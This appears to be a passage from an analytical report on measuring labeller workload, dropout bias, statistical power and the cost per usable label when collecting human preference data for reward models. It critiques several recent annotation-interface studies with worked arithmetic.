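The same thing could easily happen with a new query type. Suppose 70% of labellers are patient and rate their workload at 30 with comparisons and 32 with written reasons. The other 30% are impatient and rate it at 50 and 70. Written reasons are harder for everyone, and the true averages are 36 for comparisons and 43 for written reasons. But if all the impatient people in the written-reasons group quit, that group's average falls to 32, and written reasons look easier than comparisons (author's own arithmetic).

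Rejecting careless answers can have the same effect. Peng and colleagues rejected responses that were blank or always the same. A bored participant who only answers comparisons can pass this check by clicking at random, but in the group that writes descriptions, the same person might leave some blank and fail. So even if the groups are equally diligent at the start, the group using the richer query can be more diligent after the rejections.

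Researchers should at least report how many people started, finished and failed the checks in each group. They can also calculate how much the missing people might matter. If 36% of a group is missing and the scale runs from 1 to 7, the group's true average could lie anywhere in a range 2.2 points wide (author's own arithmetic). According to Collins, the dropout rate halved when researchers told people how important it was not to quit midway and asked them to write out the sentence "I will answer open-ended questions". Showing everyone an example of the most demanding query before assigning them to groups should also help, because those who dislike it would leave before they could unbalance the comparison.

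Dropout biases a within-subjects study, where each person uses both interfaces, less than a between-subjects one, because anyone who quits is left out of the results for both interfaces. The study can still underestimate the burden, because the people who finish are those who could tolerate both.

### Thirty answers are not thirty people

Twelve people who answer 30 queries each provide 360 answers, and it is tempting to analyse them as 360 independent pieces of evidence. They aren't independent, because a slow person is slow 30 times. If m is the number of answers per person and ICC is the share of the variation that comes from stable differences between people, then

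equivalent number of independent answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.3, the 360 answers carry only as much information as about 37 independent ones. Asking each person more questions hardly helps, because 12 people can never provide more than the equivalent of 12/0.3 = 40 independent answers. If a researcher compares two such groups and treats all the answers as independent, the chance of a false positive is about 53% instead of 5% (author's calculation).

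The simplest solution is to average each person's answers and analyse the averages. A mixed-effects model does the same job more flexibly. For ratings or logarithms of times, it might say

y = β₀ + β₁x + u + vx + w + e

Here x is 0 for the old interface and 1 for the new one, so β₁ is the average effect of the new interface. The term u is how far this person usually is from the average, v is how much this person's reaction to the new interface differs from the average reaction, w is the difficulty of this pair of options, and e is random error. The model estimates how widely u, v and w vary and includes that variation in the uncertainty of β₁.

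Leaving out v is a common temptation, because the model is then easier to fit. But that assumes that everyone reacts to the new interface in the same way. If N people each answer m queries per interface, and pairs are equally difficult, then

variance of the estimated effect = (σ_v² + 2σ_e²/m) / N

where σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of v and e. More queries per person reduce only the part with σ_e. If people really do react differently, the only way to learn the average reaction precisely is to ask more people.

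A mixed-effects model is most useful when people answer different numbers of queries or see different pairs, which happens whenever an algorithm picks the next pair. It can't make up for a lack of people, because three labellers are too few to estimate how much labellers in general vary.

### Nearly the same difference, with two different p-values

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a recent robot study, contains both kinds of comparison. In the study, someone has taught a robot to carry coffee but has neglected one goal, such as keeping away from a laptop. The study tested two improvements. The robot can choose pairs of movements that differ on the neglected goal, and it can tell the person to focus on that goal.

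Combining these gives four conditions, and 12 people tried all of them in orders taken from a Williams Latin square. In each condition, each person answered 20 preference queries and then completed the NASA-TLX. The table gives the average raw scores.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard choice of pairs | 24.7 | 17.6 |
| Targeted choice of pairs | 25.1 | 17.2 |

With the standard choice of pairs, the explanation reduced workload by 7.1 points (p = .044 after correction for multiple comparisons). The uncorrected 95% interval is 2.0 to 12.2.

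Merker and colleagues then compared the explanation conditions with data from an earlier study, in which 12 other people corrected a robot by moving its arm. Workload averaged 17.4 for the queries and 24.2 for moving the arm. The 6.8-point difference is almost as large as the one above, but it is not significant (p = .205, interval −4.0 to 17.6). Matching the precision of the within-subjects comparison would have required about 60 people per group. Together, the two results imply that a person's scores in different conditions correlated at roughly 0.8 (author's own arithmetic).

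The comparison with the earlier study has other weaknesses. People were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and those who answered queries with explanations had also answered some without them, which may have made the explained ones seem easy. Moving a robot arm is physically harder than clicking, and the physical question alone accounts for 4.7 points of the 6.8-point difference (author's own arithmetic). Without that question, the averages are 20.1 and 22.7 (p = .658). Merker and colleagues say only that they found no evidence of increased cognitive workload, and the data would also fit a considerable increase or decrease.

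In the main study, a wish to please the researchers could not have biased the evidence about choosing pairs, because the instructions didn't reveal which pairs were targeted. Participants could see the explanations, however, so politeness may have contributed to the lower ratings. Yet when they ranked the four conditions at the end, they did not significantly prefer those with explanations (p = .231), and one said they liked balancing the goals themselves. People who only wanted to please the researchers would probably have ranked the explanations higher, although 12 rankings are too few to be sure.

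The true benefit of the explanations may be larger than 7 points because of carry-over. Every condition used the same two neglected goals, so someone who had already heard that the robot was unsure about the laptop could keep watching the laptop in a later condition that gave no explanation. The study is reasonable evidence that telling people what to focus on makes a short session easier. It doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong goal, because the researchers gave it the right one.

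### Seven sessions out of ten

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a within-subjects study in which ten experts taught a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. Each expert spent 21 minutes with pairwise comparisons and 21 minutes with the groupwise interface, in counterbalanced order. Fixing the time is a good idea because any gain in the final result is then a gain per minute.

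For seven of the ten experts, the groupwise interface produced the better-trained robot. A sign test shows how surprising that would be if each interface were equally likely to win. The chance of seven or more wins out of ten is

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.17

and the two-sided p-value is .34. The 95% interval for the true share of wins runs from 35% to 93%. Nine wins would have been significant (p = .02), but if the groupwise interface really won 70% of the time, a study with ten experts would see nine or more wins only 15% of the time (author's own arithmetic).

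The average score was 1,043 with the groupwise interface and 648 with pairwise comparisons, but the researchers say they can't claim statistical significance. One groupwise session scored over 2,500, so the other nine averaged at most about 880 (this report's calculation). Having the same experts use both interfaces also can't remove the luck involved in training. When the researchers trained the same robot five times with simulated labellers, the scores had a standard deviation of 471 for pairwise comparisons and 443 for the groupwise interface, both larger than the gap of 395 between the human averages. Training several robots from each expert's answers would have reduced this noise without taking more of the experts' time.

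The evidence about quantity is stronger. Nine of the ten experts gave more preferences with the groupwise interface, and the average increase was 86.7%. But a single decision can produce several preferences. When an expert says that one group of eight movements is better than another, the system records eight preferences, and if the expert is wrong, many of the eight may be wrong together. The error rates of 10.8% for groupwise and 12.8% for pairwise preferences are therefore less precise than they would be if every preference were a separate decision. The study supports the claim that the interface yields more labels per minute, but it provides only weak evidence that those labels train better robots.

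### Three annotators and three tools

A well-balanced study can still have too few people to support conclusions about labellers in general. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for correcting chatbot answers. The labeller replaces the first wrong word, and the chatbot rewrites everything after it. The researchers compared the tool with POTATO, in which labellers edited the whole answer by hand, and Argilla, in which they ranked four answers.

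Three annotators, none of them developers of onPanda, worked on 21 prompts that asked for descriptions of images. A Latin square assigned each prompt to a different annotator in each of the three tools, so nobody saw a prompt twice. Each person used each tool on seven prompts, then rated the tool on an adapted NASA-TLX from 0 to 10.

| Tool | Median time per prompt | Mean time per prompt | Workload, 0–10 |
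|---|---|---|---|
| onPanda | 330 s | 516 s | 3.1 |
| Argilla | 336 s | 684 s | 5.4 |
| POTATO | 681 s | 711 s | 6.8 |

The design controls well for easy prompts and fast annotators, since every tool got the same share of both. But the workload scores come from only three people, and Yang and colleagues report no significance tests. Even if all three found onPanda easier than Argilla, a sign test would give p = .25. A paired t-test would reach significance only if the standard deviation of the three differences were below about 0.9 points (author's own arithmetic). Readers can't check this because the paper gives only the averages, although all nine scores would have fit in a small table.

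The times are better evidence, at least about these three annotators, because they come from 21 prompts per tool. The median time for editing by hand was twice that for onPanda. Argilla had nearly the same median as onPanda but a much higher mean, which Yang and colleagues attribute to reviewing four long answers on hard prompts. Ranking in Argilla also produced an acceptable answer for only 11 of the 21 prompts, while the other two tools let people keep editing until the answer was good enough.

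Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of the way of working from those of the software. A different program for ranking answers might have scored better than Argilla. Their study justifies a larger trial of onPanda, but it isn't enough to predict how demanding other labellers would find it.

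## From effort and time to the cost of a dataset

The three annotators who tried onPanda spent about half as long on each prompt as when they edited by hand, but a dataset made with it wouldn't necessarily cost half as much. An employer also pays for recruitment, training, checking, software and answers that turn out to be useless. The usable answers may improve a reward model a lot or very little.

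### A formula for the cost of a label

Suppose an employer collects n answers from L labellers. Each answer takes a paid time t at an hourly wage w, and checking it costs c. Recruiting and training a labeller costs h, and the instructions and software cost F in total. If a share u of the answers is usable, then

cost per usable label = (n × (w × t + c) + L × h + F) / (n × u)

For example, suppose 50 labellers earn £12 an hour and give 10,000 answers in total, each taking one minute. Each answer then costs 20p in wages. If checking adds 5p per answer, recruitment and training cost £20 per person and the software costs £2,000, the total is £5,500, of which labelling wages make up only 36%. If 80% of the answers are usable, each usable label costs 69p.

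If a new interface adds 18 seconds to every answer, the wage bill rises by 30%, but a usable label costs 11% more. The cost per usable label would stay the same if the new interface also raised the usable share from 80% to 89%. If the same 50 people gave 100,000 answers instead, fixed costs would be a smaller share of the total, and the extra 18 seconds would make a usable label 21% more expensive (author's own arithmetic throughout the example).

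A cheap label is no bargain if the reward model learns little from it, so the employer should also divide by what each label teaches:

cost of learning = cost per usable label / learning per usable label

The usual study of an interface supplies only some of these numbers.

| Term | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Paid time per answer | A clock that runs whenever the labeller is on paid time |
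| Wage | The contract, or the lowest pay that attracts enough people |
| Checking | The checkers' own hours |
| Recruitment and training | Records of who joined, how long they trained and when they left |
| Software | Developers' hours and computing bills |
| Usable share | Counts of rejected, skipped and contradictory answers |
| Learning per label | Answers with a known key, or a reward model trained on the labels |

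The table does not include ratings of effort and frustration. Effort and frustration affect the cost only if they lead people to quit, make more mistakes or demand more money.

### Paid hours and logged hours

Even the time term is hard to fill in, because logged labelling time leaves out much of a session. In the FARPLS study, people spent about 22 minutes labelling with the conventional interface and 31 with FARPLS, but Lyu and colleagues report that whole sessions lasted 90 to 120 minutes. The sessions also included instructions, a questionnaire and an interview, and the logged times exclude video loading. Dividing the whole session by the 115 answers gives 47 to 63 seconds per answer, roughly three to five times the logged time (author's own arithmetic).

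A company collecting labels wouldn't interview everyone afterwards, so a cost estimate based on session length would be too high. But the company would still need to give instructions, and its labellers would still wait for videos. If it paid them by the hour, it would be paying for that waiting time.

Including time that both interfaces share reduces the percentage difference between them. Labelling took 39% longer with FARPLS, but if everyone also spent an hour on other things, the whole session would be only 11% longer. With ten times as many pairs per person and the same extra hour, the session would be 31% longer (author's own arithmetic). Reporting labelling time and shared time separately lets readers calculate the difference for a job of any length.

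### Recent prices

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which trained reward models on a mixture of human and AI labels, puts the cost of a human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70 and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. If the quickest pairs were also the cheapest, pay ranged from $36 an hour for the quickest to $8.40 for the slowest (author's arithmetic). An average time would have been more useful for planning than the two extremes.

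Several of the project's researchers annotated pairs without pay. Annotators could use search engines and chatbots, and they discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. Another employer would have to pay for all the hours worked, including those spent on discarded pairs.

Other recent work relies on older prices. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compare human and AI-generated preference data at equal cost. They assume each human sample costs $1.30 in labour alone, based on dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid its crowd workers by the number of samples. Their AI-generated samples cost one to two cents each.

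At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human samples or many thousands of AI-generated ones. Human data never outperformed AI-generated data at equal cost. On a test of helpfulness, it overtook AI-generated data for two of the three models trained, but only with 10,000 human samples, which cost $13,000.

Banerjee and colleagues check that their conclusions hold for prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but the conclusions might not hold at *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s prices. At $0.10 each, the 10,000 human samples would cost $1,000, and human data would outperform AI-generated data at equal cost for those two models. At $0.70 each, the samples would cost $7,000, and AI-generated data would still be far cheaper (author's own arithmetic).

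But the two prices cover different work. *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s annotators judged pairs that already existed, while people in the 2022 project had to write to a chatbot and try to provoke harmful answers. A price per label is hard to use unless the source reports whether it includes writing the prompts.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* also offers a budgeting recipe that adds the costs of human labels, AI labels guided by human examples, and automatic filtering. Its worked example has a budget of $50,000 and assumes prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 per pair. It suggests spending $25,000 on 50,000 human labels and the rest on 500,000 guided AI labels and several million filtered pairs. But the guided labels would use all of the remaining $25,000, and each million filtered pairs would cost another $10,000 (author's own arithmetic). The recipe has no separate term for recruitment, training or software.

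### Answers that don't survive

The share of items that are usable can affect the price of a dataset as much as the wage does. *Omni-Reward* (2025) is a test set for reward models that handle text, images and other media. Three PhD students wrote criteria and then used them to judge pairs of outputs. The researchers discarded 23% of the items because the criteria were invalid, and then 15% because the students' preferences conflicted. They kept 3,725 pairs, which is 62% of the original items if the 15% refers to all items, or 65% if it refers only to those left after the first cut.

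Three people judged each pair, so each pair that was kept took between 3.5 and 4.8 judgements on average. The lower figure assumes that nobody judged the items with invalid criteria (author's own arithmetic). Reporting only the average time per judgement would leave out most of this work.

Strict filtering can remove valid labels. If three careful people disagree about which of two pictures is more appealing, each may be reporting a real preference. Discarding the pair makes the dataset more consistent, but it also makes it more expensive and removes cases where people's tastes differ.

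### A slower interface that may be cheaper

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off between time and accuracy. Its interface helps people compare two long chatbot answers. It uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant claims and draws lines between similar ones. The plain interface shows only the two answers.

The researchers recruited 160 people, who each made five comparisons with each interface, in counterbalanced order. They counted a choice as correct if it matched the preference recorded in an existing dataset. Accuracy was 61.6% with the plain interface and 66.3% with DxHF (p = .029), but comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF.

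Participants disagreed about whether DxHF felt slower. One wrote that it "makes the comparison easier and faster", while another found the plain interface much easier because it had less distracting information. Shi and colleagues collected comments and ratings of confidence, but no ratings of effort or frustration. The person who found DxHF faster may have been faster with it, even if people were slower with it on average. Comparing each person's impression with their recorded times would have shown whether this was the case.

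Each participant received £6 for about half an hour, or 60p per comparison including the tutorials. At £6 per half hour, an extra 18 seconds costs 6p (author's arithmetic). To decide whether 4.7 percentage points of accuracy are worth 6p, we need to put a value on accuracy.

One way is to treat a label as a noisy yes/no signal. If a label is right with probability p, it provides

information = 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

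A label provides one bit of information if it is always right and none if it is a coin flip. At 61.6% accuracy it provides 0.039 bits, and at 66.3% it provides 0.078. The gain of 4.7 points doubles the information because, close to 50%, information grows with the square of the margin above the 50% people would get by guessing, and that margin grew from 11.6 to 16.3 points.

If the plain interface takes T seconds per comparison, the two provide information at the same rate when

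0.078 / (T + 18) = 0.039 / T

which gives T = 18 seconds. If plain comparisons take longer than that, DxHF provides more information for the same wages (author's own arithmetic throughout).

The paper's text doesn't give the average time for plain comparisons, but the researchers excluded people who took less than 10 seconds per response and chose chatbot answers with at least five sentences each. Reading two five-sentence answers, with 15 words per sentence, takes about 38 seconds at 240 words a minute. If a plain comparison took that long, DxHF would provide about 35% more information per minute (author's own arithmetic). If many people only skimmed, it could provide less.

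A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. If three people each answer with 61.6% accuracy and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 67.1% of the time, about as often as one person using DxHF. Three plain answers take longer than one DxHF answer if each plain answer takes more than 9 seconds (author's own arithmetic). In practice, people often make the same mistake about the same pair, which makes the majority less accurate than 67.1%.

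### How firm is the 18-second figure?

The break-even time depends most on the assumed accuracy gain. The 95% interval for that gain, estimated from the p-value, is about 0.5 to 8.9 percentage points. The table shows how the break-even time changes with the gain and other assumptions (author's own arithmetic).

| Assumption | Plain comparison time at which the interfaces break even |
|---|---|
| Accuracies as reported | 18 seconds |
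| DxHF adds only 0.5 points of accuracy | About 200 seconds |
| DxHF adds 8.9 points | 8 seconds |
| The answer key is right only about 75% of the time | 17 seconds |
| Checking and other costs equal 10 seconds of wages per answer on both interfaces | 8 seconds |
| Splitting the texts into claims costs 1p per pair | 21 seconds |

The answer key may contain errors, because it consists of other people's choices. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the dataset's creators reported that annotators agreed on only 63% of pairs. If their errors were independent, each annotator was right about 75% of the time. The true accuracy of Shi and colleagues' participants would then be about 73% with the plain interface and 82% with DxHF. Each label would provide roughly four times as much information as the simple calculation suggests, but the break-even time would hardly change, because the increase is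 about the same for both interfaces (author's own arithmetic).

This wouldn't hold if the key and DxHF had the same bias. A language model splits the text, and another model selects which claims to fade. If the models emphasise what attracted the original annotators, DxHF could raise agreement with the key without helping people judge better.

The study also used only ten pairs of answers. The interval above reflects variation between people, not between pairs, so another ten pairs might have shown a much larger gain or none. The formula also assumes that every label is equally likely to be right. If people guessed at random on half the pairs and got 73.2% of the rest right, the average would still be 61.6%, but the labels would give a learner twice as much information if the guessed pairs were marked (author's own arithmetic).

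Labellers open DxHF's list of claims by clicking a button, so they could do this only when they are unsure. When Shi and colleagues excluded participants who had rated themselves fully certain, the gain in accuracy rose to 6.4 points. Using the list only for difficult pairs might keep most of the gain and avoid some of the extra 18 seconds, though the study didn't test this.

The employer could also leave out parts of the interface that cost more than they contribute. In a second study, 36 people made three comparisons with each of three versions. They answered correctly 66.7% of the time with the full version (72 of 108 answers), 65.7% without links between claims (71), and 63% without fading (68). The counts are this report's own calculation. A difference of one answer can't show whether the links are worth building, although participants rated the full version the most useful.

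### From information to a better reward model

Bits are only a proxy for what a reward model learns, because even an accurate label adds nothing if it repeats what the model has already learned. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small starting set brought almost no improvement. A model trained on 290,000 filtered pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

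The first labels can even make a model worse. When Banerjee and colleagues trained one model to summarise texts, an AI judge initially preferred its summaries to reference summaries 41% of the time. After the model was trained on 230 human samples, that rate fell to 20%. The model needed about 6,000 samples, or $7,800 at their assumed price, to return to its starting rate. They suspect that a small amount of training damaged a skill the model already had. A researcher therefore can't measure the cost of learning in a small study and multiply it by the size of the dataset.

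How people express their preferences also matters. Models trained on comparisons by instructed annotators became steadily more helpful as the budget grew, but training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes left models in all three families worse than before. Reddit votes are cheap because nobody pays the voters, but people also vote for jokes, and a comment that more people see can collect more votes.

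Labels within a single dataset can also differ in cost, because some items take longer to label than others. Methods that choose which items people should label next traditionally treat every label as equally expensive. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008) studied such methods in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation* and found that the best one depends on how the researcher measures cost. For example, if one method needs 1,000 labels at 20 seconds each and another needs 800 harder ones at 30 seconds each, the second saves 200 labels but takes 6.7 hours instead of 5.6 (this report's arithmetic).

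Newer theoretical work allows for different costs but doesn't always measure them. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed budget between plain preferences, which cost 1 unit, and fuller labels, which also include the true outcome and cost ρ units, where ρ is any number above 1. With a budget of 1,000 and ρ = 2, buying 300 fuller labels leaves enough for 400 plain ones. With ρ = 3, it leaves enough for 100 (this report's arithmetic). Timing people on both kinds of question would give a realistic value of ρ, if the time included training and rejected answers.

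### How frustration could raise the bill

Frustrated labellers may leave, and the employer then has to train someone else. Suppose training takes two hours and costs £24 in wages. This adds 1.2p to the cost of each answer if the labeller gives 2,000 answers, but 12p if they quit after 200, which is twice the cost of DxHF's extra 18 seconds (author's own arithmetic). A slower interface could therefore be cheaper if fewer labellers quit when using it.

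Some evidence suggests that demanding questions make people quit within minutes. In the gun-control experiment described earlier, only people who had to explain their views in writing dropped out. But the experiment doesn't show that they left out of frustration, since they may have decided that the pay was too low for so much typing. It is also weak evidence about contractors, who lose an income if they leave.

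The turnover that matters for a large dataset happens over weeks or months, so half-hour studies can't measure it. Developers who employ labellers for long periods are much better placed to measure it. *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s nine months of annotation would have been long enough, but its description of the annotators covers their number, speed and cost, not how they felt about the work or how many left.

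In a simple but useful survey, the employer could ask labellers every week how frustrating the work was and whether they expected to continue, then record who was still there a month later. If the most frustrated people left sooner, that would suggest frustration contributed, but they might also have had better job offers. Randomly assigning labellers to one of two interfaces would give more convincing evidence, because the employer could then compare how many people left each group.

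Frustration could also lead to mistakes. Lyu and colleagues concluded from interviews with 12 people that mental fatigue may make labels worse, but interviews can't measure how much worse. Hata and colleagues found little decline in accuracy among crowd workers, who could stop whenever they liked. Frustration may well lead to mistakes among people who can't stop, but nobody can yet say how many.

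Even a small effect of frustration on accuracy would be expensive. If accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.3%, each label would provide 12% less information, and the employer would need about 14% more labels to compensate (author's own arithmetic). Few studies of labelling interfaces are large enough to detect a one-point change in accuracy, so this cost could easily go unnoticed.

### The lowest pay people will accept

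Finally, people may want more money for unpleasant work. Economists call the lowest hourly pay at which someone will do a task their reservation wage. Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, describe the decision to work with a simple inequality:

pay + pleasant aspects − unpleasant aspects ≥ value of the next best use of the time

with everything expressed in money per hour. If an interface is so irritating that the unpleasant aspects grow by £1 an hour, the employer has to raise the pay by £1 to keep a labeller who was only just willing to work.

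Surveys that ask people for their lowest acceptable wage invite bargaining, so Horton and Chilton inferred it from behaviour. Crowd workers clicked back and forth between two bars on a screen, in blocks of ten, and could stop after any block. Each block paid less than the one before. In one experiment, the total pay after y blocks was

10 × (1 − 2^(−y/10)) cents

so it rose quickly at first and never reached 10 cents. Suppose someone needs 8 seconds per block and stops after ten. The tenth block paid 0.36 cents, or $1.61 an hour, and the next would have paid 0.33 cents, or $1.51 an hour. This person's reservation wage must lie between those two figures (author's own arithmetic).

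The median reservation wage was $1.38 an hour, which is out of date as a price. Peng and colleagues paid $16 an hour, and Shi and colleagues paid £6 for half an hour, or £12 an hour. A reservation wage is also a poor guide to fair pay, because it is the least people would accept.

The study's estimate of how labour supply responds to pay is more useful here. Around the median, a 1% increase in the wage raised the number of people willing to work by 0.43%. If the same held for labelling, an employer that lost 10% of its labellers because of an irritating interface would have to raise wages by roughly a quarter to replace them (this report's calculation), unless it had a long waiting list.

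In one of the experiments, some people had to move the mouse six times as far between the bars. This lowered their hourly pay, so the model predicts that they would stop earlier. Horton and Chilton found instead that workers were insensitive to how long the task took, although they clearly responded to pay. Labellers might therefore accept a slower interface without asking for more money. If they are paid per answer, they would earn less per hour and the dataset would cost the same.

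### Letting people choose between interfaces

A researcher can use the same idea to put a price on the effort of a new query type. After trying both interfaces, labellers make a series of choices between 20 more minutes of plain comparisons for £4 and 20 more minutes of feature queries for £4, then £4.20, £4.40 and so on. The researcher then picks one of these choices at random and carries it out, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

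Someone who switches to feature queries at £4.60 wants 15% more money for the extra effort, which would raise the wage in the cost formula from £12 to £13.80 an hour (author's own arithmetic). Both sessions last 20 minutes, so the extra pay can't be for a longer session. Each feature query also takes longer to answer, but the formula accounts for that separately, in the time per answer.

This is closer to a cost than a frustration rating of 5 out of 7 is, but it has problems. Cheng and colleagues' market prices for crowdsourcing tasks, which also came from people's choices, matched workers' ranking of difficulty less well than most of the study's other measures did. Some of Horton and Chilton's participants worked towards an earnings target and preferred totals divisible by five, and such people might hold out for £5 because it is a round number. Others may choose feature queries just for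 a change after too many comparisons, so it would be better to let participants use each interface for an hour before they choose.

The average switching point also isn't necessarily what an employer would pay. If a third of labellers don't mind feature queries and the employer needs only that third, it may not have to pay extra. An employer that needs almost everyone has to offer enough to satisfy those who dislike the work most, and it has to pay everyone else the same higher wage unless it can pay labellers different rates.
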